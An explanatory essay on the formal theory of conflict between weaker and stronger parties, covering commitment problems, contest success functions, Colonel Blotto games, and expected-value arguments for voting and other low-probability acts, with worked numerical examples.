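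Womack claims that coercion has become less effective, and his main example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He argues that Russia would have isolated itself even if it had quickly taken Kyiv, because Ukrainians would have resisted the occupation and Finland and Sweden would still have joined NATO. Nobody can check what would have followed a quick victory. The example also shows that coercion can fail and still do terrible harm to the target. Womack doesn't count how often states' threats succeed, so his general claim needs support from statistical records.

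His argument is strongest for targets with good outside options and weaker for a small state that can sell only to one powerful neighbour. It shows how much Schelling assumed in his later work about who would give in, but it does not overturn the 1956 essay's point that the side with fewer resources can win by binding itself.

### Why a strong party's promises are hard to believe

A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if the target expects to fare better by complying than by refusing. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes a threat easier to believe, because the stronger party is more likely to win a fight, but makes a promise of restraint harder to believe, because the stronger party can easily come back with another demand.

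An experiment in March 2018 tested this on 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis, set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands administered by Japan. Some read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Participants also read either that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

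In the experiment, Chinese superiority raised the credibility of China's threat by about 0.4 on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of its assurances by about 0.2. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised the credibility of its assurances by about 0.3 without making its threat any less credible, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist. Overall, a more powerful China still met less resistance, because the gain in its threat's credibility outweighed the loss in that of its assurances. The participants were citizens of a superpower imagining a dispute over someone else's islands, so the experiment is better evidence of how people reason about promises than of how a small state's leaders would act.

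Libya illustrates the problem outside the laboratory. Before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime.

A strong party can gain by making itself easier to punish. Schelling observed that corporations have a legal right to be sued, which allows them to borrow money and sign contracts. A ruler whom no court can punish may be unable to borrow. Where no court exists, the parties can divide a large exchange into many small ones. Two people might each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does, but each may fear that the other will cheat. If they give a little at a time and stop when the other stops, neither risks more than one small payment. Trade on credit between central African villages and armed caravans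 raised the same problem of trust.

### When one side is growing stronger

Small steps help only if the weaker party will still be able to respond at the next step. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. They cannot trust a truce even though they understand each other perfectly, and repeated dealings don't help because a dead man cannot retaliate.

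A shift in power creates a similar problem, which *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) models. As an illustration, two states divide 100 every year, and each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream is therefore worth 1,000 today. Either state can start a war that destroys a fifth of the stream and gives the winner the remaining 800. The weaker state has a 40% chance of winning this year and no chance from next year on.

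If the two states fight now, the weaker can expect 40% of 800, or 320, and the stronger can expect 480. Both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave the weaker state 35 a year forever, which would be worth 350 to the weaker state and 650 to the stronger. But next year the stronger state could get 800 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep the deal.

The most the stronger state can credibly promise to leave the weaker state from next year on is 200, which is worth 180 today. Even if it also hands over the entire 100 this year, the weaker state gets only 280, less than it expects from fighting. So the weaker state fights, although it will probably lose and neither side has misjudged the other. The stronger state would be better off if it could commit to leaving the weaker state more in later years, but it has no way to do so.

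The speed of the change matters as much as its size. In Powell's model, bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could take by force grows in one year by more than war would waste. Here it grows by 240 in today's terms, and war would waste 200. If the weaker state's chance of winning instead fell by ten percentage points a year, the stronger state could let the weaker one take everything for the first four years and 20 a year after that. This would be worth about 475 to the weaker state, enough for it to keep the peace. A weaker party therefore has reason to slow the other's rise even if it cannot stop it.

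The model assumes that a war settles the division for good, but real wars often don't. It also implies that a rising state should avoid war and wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that some weak but rising states, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War, went to war anyway.

Fearon found in a separate model that when the weaker state's concessions of territory cause the shift in power, the result depends on how strongly territory affects each side's chance of winning a war. If a little territory changes the odds a lot, the stronger state takes one slice after another until the weaker one has little or nothing left. If the odds change less, the concessions eventually stop at a stable division.

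### Turning a brief threat into a lasting gain

Sometimes a weaker party is unusually strong, but only temporarily. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this idea to explain why ruling elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote. Poor people could threaten a revolution in a crisis, when they were angry and organised, but not in ordinary years. An elite that promised them higher spending could cut it again once the threat had passed.

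Suppose a revolt would be worth 300 to the poor, the elite can pay them at most 40 a year, and both sides again value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. A promise to pay 40 every year would be worth 400 if the elite kept it. But if the poor can threaten a revolt in only one later year out of ten, the elite will have reason to pay only in those years. The promise is then worth 40 now plus an average of 4 a year after that, or 76 in all once discounted. This is less than the 300 from a revolt, so the poor revolt.

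If the elite gives them the vote instead, they can set taxes themselves in the quiet years. Even if this brings them only 35 a year, it is worth 350, so they accept. The elite also accepts if it would lose everything in a revolution. A threat that lasts a few months can therefore win an institution that lasts for decades, even though it could not have won a lasting policy.

A more durable threat of revolt may lead to less democracy. If the poor could revolt in eight years out of ten, the elite's promise of payments would be worth 328. The poor would not need the vote, because they could enforce the payments themselves.

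The argument depends on the vote being harder to take back than the payments. If the elite can easily cancel elections once unrest has passed, extending the vote is no more credible than promising payments. Poor voters may also be unable to promise the rich credibly that taxes will stay moderate. Powell (2004) found that Acemoglu and Robinson's account of coups relies on the same mechanism as models of civil war and preventive war. In each, a side that is temporarily strong uses force because it cannot trust what it will get later.

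### Why a ruler might leave people something

A party that can take everything may still take only part, even without having promised to. The economist Mancur Olson compared a roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, with a stationary one, who stays and lives off it. The stationary bandit has reason to leave people enough to keep producing.

Let S be what the ruler gets by seizing everything now, s what he can take each year after that, T a steady yearly tax, and d his patience, meaning the value he puts today on a pound next year. The tax brings him T + dT + d²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − d). Seizure brings him S now and then s every year, which adds up to S + ds/(1 − d). He prefers the tax if:

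T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives:

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is what he loses next year by seizing, discounted by his patience, and the right side is what he gains this year. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, d must be at least two thirds.

A ruler who may not be in power next year will care less about next year's taxes. If he values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's but has only a 70% chance of keeping his throne, his effective d is 0.63 and he takes everything. With an 80% chance it is 0.72, and he holds back. Subjects may therefore be safer under a secure ruler than under one who expects to fall.

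The people can also lower the d required by hiding part of their wealth. If this reduces S to 70, a d of one half is enough. The required d rises if the ruler can bring in other workers after a seizure. If he can still take 30 a year, d has to be at least 0.86. If he can take 40, the same as the tax, no ruler with a d below 1 will hold back.

Martin McGuire and Olson also asked how much a secure ruler would take. Suppose people would produce 160 without any tax, and each percentage point of tax cuts output by 1% of that amount. A 50% tax then reduces output to 80 and raises 40, the most the ruler can get. A 25% tax would raise only 30 but leave the people with 90 instead of 40. The ruler therefore limits the tax to maximize his revenue, but the people would prefer a much lower rate. He may still pay for some things they want. Since he collects half of any extra output, he gains from building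 a road if it increases output by more than twice its cost.

### When the stronger party can predict the weaker one

Schelling's commitments work only if the other side knows about them. A stronger party that could predict the weaker one's behaviour would know without seeing a contract or a device. Suppose it offers the weaker party a share of 100, and both sides get nothing if the weaker party refuses. Even 1 is better than nothing, so the weaker party should accept it, and the stronger party therefore offers 1. But if the stronger party can tell that the weaker one has a settled policy of refusing anything below 40, its best offer is 40.

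A weaker party can't bluff a perfect predictor, so it must really be disposed to refuse low offers. That disposition can also help when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the stronger party predicts correctly nine times in ten, and offers 40 to those it expects to refuse a low offer and 1 to everyone else. A party that would refuse the low offer gets 36 on average, since it gets 40 nine times in ten and nothing the other time. A party that would accept anything gets only 4.9 on average.

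Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to refuse an offer of 1 once it has arrived. Those who judge the act alone see refusing as a loss of 1, while those who judge the policy also count the better offers it helps bring in other cases. The dispute matters because a weaker party that expects to change its mind at the last moment does not have the policy, and a good predictor will know this.

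The stronger party can reply by committing first. If it binds itself to offer everyone 1, whatever it predicts, and the weaker party finds out in time, a policy of refusal no longer brings a better offer. Being good at prediction can therefore be a handicap, because a party that foresees a refusal has a reason to raise its offer. Schelling noticed that someone who cannot receive letters, and is known to be out of reach, has the same kind of advantage, because nothing the other side writes can deter him.

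Each side therefore has reason to bind itself as early as possible, even before it understands the situation well. Decision theorists call this a commitment race. If the stronger party has bound itself to keep 99 and the weaker one has bound itself to refuse anything less than 40, both get nothing. Schelling described the same deadlock between two people bargaining by post who each sign a binding final offer before the other's arrives.

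*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) uses a simple game to show how bad such a race can be. Two players can each claim or give up an asset worth 99. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In two stable outcomes, one player always claims the asset and the other always gives it up. In a third, each claims it with a probability of 99%, so they fight about 98% of the time and on average neither gains anything. If each lost 891 in a fight instead, then in this third outcome each would claim the asset only 10% of the time and they would fight 1% of the time.

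Myerson argues that a shared idea of who ought to have a disputed asset can determine who gets it, even among selfish people, because nobody gains by claiming what the other is sure to claim. Such an idea can favour the weaker side, as respect for borders does, or the stronger.

A weaker party can reduce the risk of deadlock by refusing low offers only some of the time. Suppose the two parties are dividing 100, and the weaker one considers 40 its fair share. If it refuses an offer of 1 with a probability of 40%, the stronger party expects slightly less from that offer than the 60 it would keep by offering 40. If the stronger party sincerely thinks 37 is fair and offers that, a 5% chance of refusal is enough to remove its advantage, and the two will usually still agree. Schelling worked out commitments of this kind, in which a player binds itself to certain odds instead of a definite act.

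No policy of refusal helps the weaker party if the stronger one can do better without an agreement. In the earlier example of two states disputing territory, the stronger state could expect 70 from a war. If the weaker state were known to refuse anything less than 40, the stronger one could get at most 60 from an agreement, so a stronger state that predicted this perfectly would attack.

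## Contest models: when the poorer side gains ground by fighting

In the earlier example of two states disputing territory, the stronger one had a 0.9 probability of winning a war, however hard either side fought. Economists who study contests let that probability depend on how much each side chooses to spend on fighting. The richer side can spend more, but it may not want to, because it has other uses for its resources.

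Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones. He argued that this happens because the poorer side has good reason to fight harder, meaning that it puts a larger share of its resources into the conflict.

### Producing or fighting

Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations of the model. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts, F₁ for the richer side and F₂ for the poorer, decide how they share it:

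poorer side's share = F₂ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

Economists call a formula like this a contest success function. The exponent m measures the decisiveness of the conflict, meaning how strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in outcome. A side that spends twice as much on fighting as its rival gets 67% of the pool if m is 1 and 94% if m is 4.

Suppose the richer side has 75, the poorer side has 25, m is 1, and total output is the sum of what the two sides put into production. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own plans, each spends 25 on fighting, which is a third of the richer side's resources and all of the poorer side's. Because they spend the same amount, they split the pool equally. The pool contains only the 50 that the richer side still produces, so each gets 25.

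The richer side stops at 25 because another unit of fighting would bring it no net gain. That unit would raise its share by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.5 in a pool of 50, but it would also take one unit out of production, half of which the richer side would have received. The poorer side faces the same calculation, so both want to devote the same amount to fighting, which is a larger fraction of the poorer side's budget.

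The general case takes only a few lines. Let Y be total output and R the two sides' combined resources. Each side adds to its fighting effort until the gain equals the loss, which gives:

F₁ = m × (poorer side's share) × Y

F₂ = m × (richer side's share) × Y

Dividing one side's first-order condition by the other's gives F₁/F₂ = (F₂/F₁)ᵐ, which holds only if the two sides put equal effort into fighting. Each side then spends mR / (2(1 + m)), where R is their combined resources. With m = 1 this is a quarter of R, so a poorer side with at least a quarter of the combined resources can match its rival and get half the output.

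A side with less than a quarter of the combined resources, R, spends everything it has, R₂, on fighting. With F₂ = R₂, the richer side's condition becomes (F₁ + R₂)² = R₂ × R. The poorer side's share of the output, R₂ / (F₁ + R₂), therefore equals √(R₂/R), the square root of its share of resources. A side outmatched 100 to 1 has 1/101 of the resources and gets about 10% of the output.

If m is 4, the poorer side can keep half the output only if it has at least 40% of the resources. When the richer side has 100 times the resources of the poorer side, the ratio f of the richer side's fighting effort to the poorer side's solves f⁵ + 5f = 400, so f is about 3.29. The poorer side's share is then 1 / (1 + f⁴), or 0.85%.

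| Ratio of resources | Poorer side's share of resources | Its share of output if m = 1 | Its share of output if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 50% | 21% |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 30% | 6.2% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.99% | 10% | 0.85% |

In the last three rows, the poorer side gets less than its share of resources if m is 4. This fits Hirshleifer's qualification that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only if conflict is decisive enough. Experimenters have since tested the paradox in the laboratory.

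A poorer side can get a larger share of the output and still end up with less than it would have produced alone. A side with 40 out of 100 units of resources could produce 40 alone. In the contest it gets half the output, which is only 25 if m is 1 and 10 if m is 4, because the two sides put so much into fighting. At 100 to 1 with m = 1, a side that could have produced 1 alone ends up with about 9, and its rival has 82 instead of 100. When m is 1, the poorer side does better than it would alone only if it has less than a quarter of the resources, because a very poor side has little output of its own to give up and a large pool to take from.

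### How much is open to capture

The model assumes that the poorer side can capture anything the richer side produces, but few small states could hope to capture a tenth of a great power's national income. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, covers the more realistic case of two nations fighting over a single outside resource.

Suppose the resource is worth 100 and m is 1. If both nations can afford to spend 25 on the war, they do, and each has an even chance of winning. If the poorer nation has only 4, it spends all of it. The richer nation's best reply is to spend 16, which leaves the poorer one a 20% chance of winning. The result is the same whether the richer nation has 1,000 or a million. The poorer nation's chances depend on the ratio of what it can spend to the value of the prize, and total wealth is a poor guide to this ratio.

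According to the same notes, the result is close to an assumption, because the model doesn't let wealth make a nation better at fighting. If each unit of the richer nation's effort were nine times as effective, the poorer one could match its spending and still win only one time in ten. Wealth often buys better weapons and training, so this is a serious limit on the paradox.

### Giving up without losing everything

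The formula with m in it depends on the ratio of the two efforts. A side that spends nothing therefore loses everything, even to a single armed man. It also means that peace is never stable, because if neither side armed, either could take the whole prize with a tiny force. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unrealistic and proposed a formula based on the difference between the two efforts:

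share of side 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₁ − F₂)))

In the difference formula, k serves the same purpose as m. If side 2 spends nothing, it still keeps something, because even a victor who meets no resistance has to find and carry off the spoils. Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference formula to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information, and a victor who gets tired or distracted.

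In his example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, with k = 0.04. The first side spends about 66 and the second spends nothing. The second side keeps 6.7% of the prize, worth 6.7 to it. Matching its rival's effort would bring it half the prize, worth 50, at a cost of 66, so it does better by submitting, even though nobody has promised it anything. If both sides valued the prize at 100, neither would spend anything and each would keep half.

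As in brinkmanship, even the stronger side may give way if it has less at stake. In this example, it should give way if the weaker side can spend 66.

*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) describes insurgency as a form of conflict between submission and full-scale war. The dominant side maintains a steady level of force. The other side does nothing some or most of the time, and occasionally attacks with more force than the dominant side has in place. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy, because the dominant side is too weak to subdue the insurgents entirely and the insurgents cannot sustain constant fighting. In this model, the dominant side is the one with more at stake after adjusting for differences in cost and fighting ability.

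When effort is very decisive, the side with less at stake mostly stays out. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) finds that a side that values the prize at 100 against a rival's 400 makes no effort about 75% of the time. With more than two contestants, anyone whose valuation of the prize is below the second-highest drops out completely.

### Many battlefields

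A weak side may do better by choosing where to fight. In the Colonel Blotto game, two sides divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and each side tries to win as many as it can. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the game to the mathematician Émile Borel, who published it in 1921. They apply it to problems such as protecting computer networks and deploying rangers against poachers. In 2006, the economist Brian Roberson gave the first general solution for unequal sides and three or more equally valuable battlefields.

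Suppose a weak side with 100 soldiers fights a rival with 1,000 over 100 battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, describe how each should play. The rival sends every field a random number of soldiers between 0 and 20, averaging 10. The weak side leaves each field empty with 90% probability, so it contests about ten fields, and it sends each of those a random number from the same range. It wins about half of the fields it contests, or 5 out of 100.

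This requires randomness. If the weak side always sent one soldier to each field, the rival could send two to each and win them all with a fifth of its army. Players in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) behaved much as the theory predicts, with the weaker ones abandoning some fields at random.

With only 10 battlefields, the stronger side can send 100 soldiers to each. If it also wins ties, the weaker side cannot win any battlefield, even by sending its whole army there. Roberson's *Errata* (2010), a correction to his 2006 article, gives a formula for the cases in between, which produces the middle rows below.

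| Battlefields | Fields the weak side expects to win | Share of all fields |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 | 0.33 | 2.8% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% |

A weak side therefore gains by spreading the conflict over more fields, but only up to a point. Beyond 20 fields its share stays at 5%, half the ratio of its forces to its rival's.

Better information doesn't remove the problem either. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) examines a weak side that knows what each battlefield is worth when its rival does not. With 10 fields, a rival more than five times as strong can still guarantee itself at least half the total value on average by matching the weak side's entire army on each of the five fields it expects to be worth most.

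Luck helps the weak side more. Suppose each side's chance of winning a battlefield equals its share of the soldiers there. Both sides then spread their forces evenly, and the weak side wins about 9% of the battlefields on average, whether there are 10 or 100.

That is much less than the 30% of output that a side outmatched 10 to 1 got in Hirshleifer's model with m = 1. The stronger side in that model had a better use for most of its resources, but in the standard Blotto game unused soldiers are worthless, so the stronger side sends them all. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) lets both sides keep the value of the forces they don't use.

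Suppose a soldier who stays at home is worth 1, and each of the 100 fields is worth 8. The rival then sends only 200 of its 1,000 soldiers. The weak side sends all 100 of its soldiers and wins 25 fields, instead of the 5 it would win if the rival sent everyone. If each field were worth 50, the rival would send 500 soldiers and the weak side would win 10 fields. Once a field is worth 200 or more, the rival sends everyone and the weak side wins only 5. The poorer side's gains in these models come largely from the rival holding forces back, so they shrink when the prize is valuable enough or when the rival has no other use for its forces.

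### When one success is enough

Sometimes an attacker needs to break through at only one point, so the defender has to hold them all. For example, a power grid may fail if one key station goes down. Economists call this a weakest-link contest because the defender is only as safe as its least protected target.

Suppose a network has 10 targets. The attacker values bringing it down at 1, the defender values keeping it at 20, and the larger force wins at each target. In Kovenock and Roberson's solution, the attacker doesn't attack half the time. The other half, it picks one target at random and sends a random force between 0 and 1. The defender doesn't know which target will be attacked, so it has to put the same force at every target, also drawn at random between 0 and 1.

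The network falls 25% of the time. The attacker spends 0.25 on average and the defender 5, or 20 times as much. The attacker only breaks even on average, but the defender ends up with 10 instead of 20 after subtracting its spending and its losses when the network falls. An attacker who could credibly promise to stop might therefore be able to charge the defender for doing so.

If luck matters more, so that each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the force there, the attacker does even better. It spreads a small force over all 10 targets, and the network falls 39% of the time.

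The side that needs only one success has the advantage, and it may be the stronger side. A small country that must protect every one of its reservoirs against a much larger enemy has the harder task as well as the smaller army.

Other rules for combining battles can also hurt the weaker side. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) studied rivals who fight several battles at once for a single prize in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*. Suppose effort costs the weaker side four times as much as its rival and decisiveness is 0.5. The weaker side then has a 33% chance of winning each battle, and the same chance of winning the prize if there is only one battle. If the prize goes to whoever wins two out of three, its chance drops to 26%, because one lucky win is no longer enough. Extra battlefields helped the weaker side in the Blotto game because each field carried its own prize.

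Fan and colleagues also found that the two sides' total effort is highest when a side must lead by a set margin to take the whole prize, and the sides otherwise split it equally. The more unequal the sides, the larger the margin should be. In the same example, if a side had to win all three battles to take everything, the weaker side would win 37% of the prize on average. A weaker party with any say over the rules should therefore prefer ones that count a narrow defeat as a draw.

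### Destruction, prediction and disarmament

Hirshleifer notes that the result of a contest success function can be either a share of the prize or a probability of winning all of it. The difference matters a great deal to a weak party, because a village that keeps a tenth of its harvest may survive to the next year, while one with a one-in-ten chance of keeping anything probably won't. The two are equivalent in the models because only average gains count, and the loser loses nothing except the prize and the effort it spent. In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari let a war change how much power each side has afterwards, though the loser is still never eliminated, and find that looking ahead usually makes both sides more aggressive.

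The models also assume that the way the two sides fight doesn't change. Ewerhart shows that unsophisticated opponents can learn to play the equilibrium of his contest by repeatedly responding to each other's past behaviour. A real army can also learn to fight better, for example by finding the insurgents' refuges, which would make the conflict more decisive. In the Blotto game, an opponent that learned to predict where the weaker party would strike could win every field. Being predictable helped the weaker party convince the other side that it would refuse a low offer, but it is ruinous when the weaker party depends on surprise.

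Finally, both sides choose their efforts at the same moment, so the stronger one cannot disarm the weaker one first, though it would often want to. In the 100-to-1 contest with m = 1, the richer side ends up with 82 instead of 100, so it would be willing to spend up to 18 to prevent the fight. If it instead paid the poorer side 10 and neither side armed, the richer side would keep 90 and the poorer would have 11, more than either gets by fighting. But each would then be tempted to arm in secret, and a richer side that doubts the other's promise may prefer to disarm it. If m is 4, the richer side loses only about 4 in the contest, so it has much less reason to disarm the poorer side or pay it for peace.

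## Expected-value arguments for acting with a small chance of influence

In the contest models, even a side outmatched 100 to 1 got about a hundredth of the output, and sometimes a tenth. A single voter in a national election has far worse odds. The case for acting anyway rests on expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by the probability of bringing it about. A one in a million chance of saving the public £1 billion is worth £1,000 on average, more than a certain gain of £100.

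An act is pivotal if the collective outcome would have been different without it. For a single vote, the probability of being pivotal is Dahl's measure of power, which is the chance that a candidate wins if the voter turns out minus the chance that the candidate wins if the voter stays home. The expected-value argument depends on how fast this probability shrinks as the electorate grows.

### Why anyone votes

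In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs pointed out that a selfish and rational person would hardly ever vote, because one vote almost never changes the result. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook wrote the voter's calculation like this:

net benefit of voting = pB − C + D

Here p is the chance of changing the result, B is what the voter gains if the better candidate wins, C is the cost of voting, and D is the satisfaction the voter gets from voting, whoever wins, such as a sense of having done one's duty. If B covers only the voter's own gain, pB is tiny and D has to explain nearly all voting.

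In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) describe an election with a million voters in which each candidate is expected to get between 47% and 53% of the vote. One vote has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of changing the result. Even if the right result is worth $10,000 to the voter, that chance is worth only about 8 cents.

They replace the selfish B with one that includes other people:

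B = own benefit + α × N × average benefit to others

N is the population, and α is how much the voter values a dollar for someone else relative to a dollar for herself. Suppose a third of the population votes and electing the better candidate is worth an average of $10 per person. The expected benefit of one vote to other people is then $250 in total. A voter with an α of 0.1 should vote if it costs her less than $25. The $250 is the same in a town and in a large country, because when the population doubles, the chance that one vote changes the result halves and the number of people who benefit doubles.

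This also fits the higher turnout in close elections, which a sense of duty doesn't obviously explain. But Edlin and colleagues accept that other theories fit it too. For example, campaigns advertise more when a race is close, and that could raise turnout by itself.

### How the chance of a tie shrinks

The $250 would vanish if the chance of changing the result fell much faster than the electorate grew. Suppose again that a million people vote, and that forecasters expect one candidate to get 51%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If f is the height of the forecast's bell curve at exactly 50%, then:

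chance of a tie ≈ f / number of voters

In this example f is about 17.6, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 57,000. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote that breaks one changes the result only half the time, so the chance of changing the result is about 1 in 114,000. With ten times as many voters, both chances would be a tenth as large.

Suppose instead that each voter independently has a 51% chance of favouring that candidate. With a million voters, random variation typically moves the final share by only about 0.05 percentage points either way. A tie would require a shift of 1 point, which is 20 times as large, and its probability is about 1 in 10^90.

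| Voters | Chance of a tie if the share is uncertain (51%, standard deviation 2 points) | If each voter has exactly a 51% chance | If each voter has exactly a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 580 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 125 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 190 billion | 1 in 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 10^90 | 1 in 1,250 |

The philosopher Jason Brennan argued that voting to change the result is pointless, treating each vote as the toss of a bent coin. In his example, which Barnett (2020) examines in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, a candidate is worth $33 billion to the public, and each of 122 million voters has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. The expected value of one vote for her is then $4.77 × 10^−2650.

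Barnett replies that the same coin model makes an upset about as likely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row, although candidates with 50.5% in the polls often lose. The model leaves out the main source of doubt, which is that nobody knows the true level of support. Even someone 99% sure of the coin model should put the chance of a tie among a million voters at about 1 in 5.7 million, because of the 1% chance that the other model is right.

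Brennan (2012) concedes in *On the probability of being decisive* that the statisticians' estimates may be better than his, but complains that they had not explained where the older formula goes wrong. He adds that his case against a duty to vote doesn't depend on the formula.

### A floor under the probability

Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, found a minimum for the chance of a tie that needs only two numbers, the number of voters n and the underdog's chance of winning u. He assumes that the forecast has a single peak. At least one side of the 50% line then has no peak on it, and on that side results become more likely, or at least no less likely, towards the centre. That side has a total probability of at least u, spread over about n/2 possible results. A tie is at least as likely as the average of these, so:

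chance of a tie ≥ 2u / n

With a million voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning, the chance that one vote decides the election is at least 1 in 5 million. Barnett raises this minimum to 1 in a million by also assuming that at least half of all upsets are by less than ten points. He checked this assumption against US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, where 11 of the 12 upsets were that narrow. On his figures, voting is worthwhile for someone who cares equally about everybody if the underdog has at least a 10% chance and electing the better candidate is worth more to the average citizen than twice the cost of voting.

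These minimums are of little help in a safe seat. Gelman (2024) notes in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* that 15 to 20 million Californians vote in a presidential election and that the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million. But close results do occur. Ord describes the 1985 election for the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, where nearly 2.5 million people voted and one more vote in a single province would have decided who controlled the chamber.

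Officials would recount such a close result, but one vote can still matter when there is a recount. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, Al Franken was 215 votes behind after the first count and eventually won by 312. An extra vote slightly improves a candidate's chance of avoiding a recount or winning one. Added up over all the close results, these small effects give a vote about the same chance of changing the winner as it would have without recounts.

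The assumption that the forecast has a single peak can fail. In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, Liron and Enoch (2023) imagine a guru who tells 4% of the electorate how to vote. A candidate will get about 52% if he backs her and 48% if he backs her rival, so his choice will probably decide the election, and a result near 50% is unlikely. Suppose a million people vote, he is equally likely to back either candidate, and the forecast for each case has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The chance of a tie is then about 1 in 37 million, although Ord's formula would put it at 1 in a million or higher.

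If the standard deviation is one point instead of half a point, the chance of a tie rises to about 1 in 185,000. The objection therefore holds only if forecasts are very accurate and voters move in blocks. Liron and Enoch don't claim to know how often such cases occur.

### A presidential election

A US presidential candidate needs a majority of electoral votes to win, and most states give all of theirs to the candidate who wins the state. A voter therefore changes the result only if their state is tied and its electoral votes decide the election. In a forecast for 2016, Pierre-Antoine Kremp gave New Hampshire a 4% chance of having decisive electoral votes and, if it did, a 1 in 40,000 chance of a tie. Multiplying these gives a New Hampshire voter a 1 in a million chance of changing the result.

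A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado the chance was about 1 in 10 million. Ballot Access News' *Statisticians Say New Mexico Voters Have Most Power in Presidential Election* gives the extremes as 1 in 6.1 million for New Mexico and 1 in 490 billion for the District of Columbia. If the better candidate was worth $10 to each of 300 million Americans, the expected value of a vote was about $490 in New Mexico and less than a cent in the District, so two voters with equal resources can have very unequal influence.

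The estimates also change as the election approaches. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Neyman (2024) first put the chance that a vote in Pennsylvania would decide the election at 1 in 3 million, then raised it to about 1 in a million a week before the election. Fewer than 100,000 votes decided recent elections, but he warns against concluding that each vote in a swing state has a 1 in 100,000 chance, because nobody knows beforehand that the margin will be so small.

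### Thresholds and buffers

Many other acts matter only if they push a total past some threshold. The philosopher Shelly Kagan discussed a shopper who wonders whether buying one chicken affects how many chickens farmers raise. Suppose the butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. A shopper who has no idea how many the butcher has sold therefore causes an order for one chicken on average, as if there were no threshold.

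Mark Budolfson replied that supply chains have buffers, and that people often know they are far from a threshold. A shop might stock 1,000 chickens a week, throw away what it doesn't sell, and cut its order by 200 only if sales fall below 800. If weekly sales average 900 with a standard deviation of 25, one person who stops buying chicken has about a 1 in 190,000 chance of causing the cut, which saves about a thousandth of a chicken a week on average. If the standard deviation is 100, the average saving is about half a chicken a week.

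Kagan's average is therefore correct for someone who could be anywhere between thresholds, but far too high for someone who knows there is a large buffer, as in an election that everyone expects to be a landslide.

The averaging argument also implies that if most individual acts achieve almost nothing, the few close to the threshold achieve far more than average. A weaker party with few resources benefits from finding the threshold and waiting to act until the total is close to it. It can also join with others to cross the buffer. If 110 of the shop's customers stop buying together, average sales fall to 790 and the shop will probably cut its order. The distance to the threshold matters in the same way for a mass protest or a committed minority trying to change a group's habits.

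### Lobbying

Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied lobbying on energy policy, where the chance of influence is small and the stakes are large. She followed 538 energy policies through the US Congress of 2007 and 2008, which enacted 45 of them. She tracked policies instead of whole bills because a policy that fails in one bill can pass in another. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, failed in an energy bill and later passed as part of the financial industry bailout.

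Firms must report their total lobbying spending and the bills they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each policy. Kang therefore grouped the largest spenders into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and fitted a contest model to their behaviour. In the model, each coalition spends on a policy until another dollar would return only a dollar.

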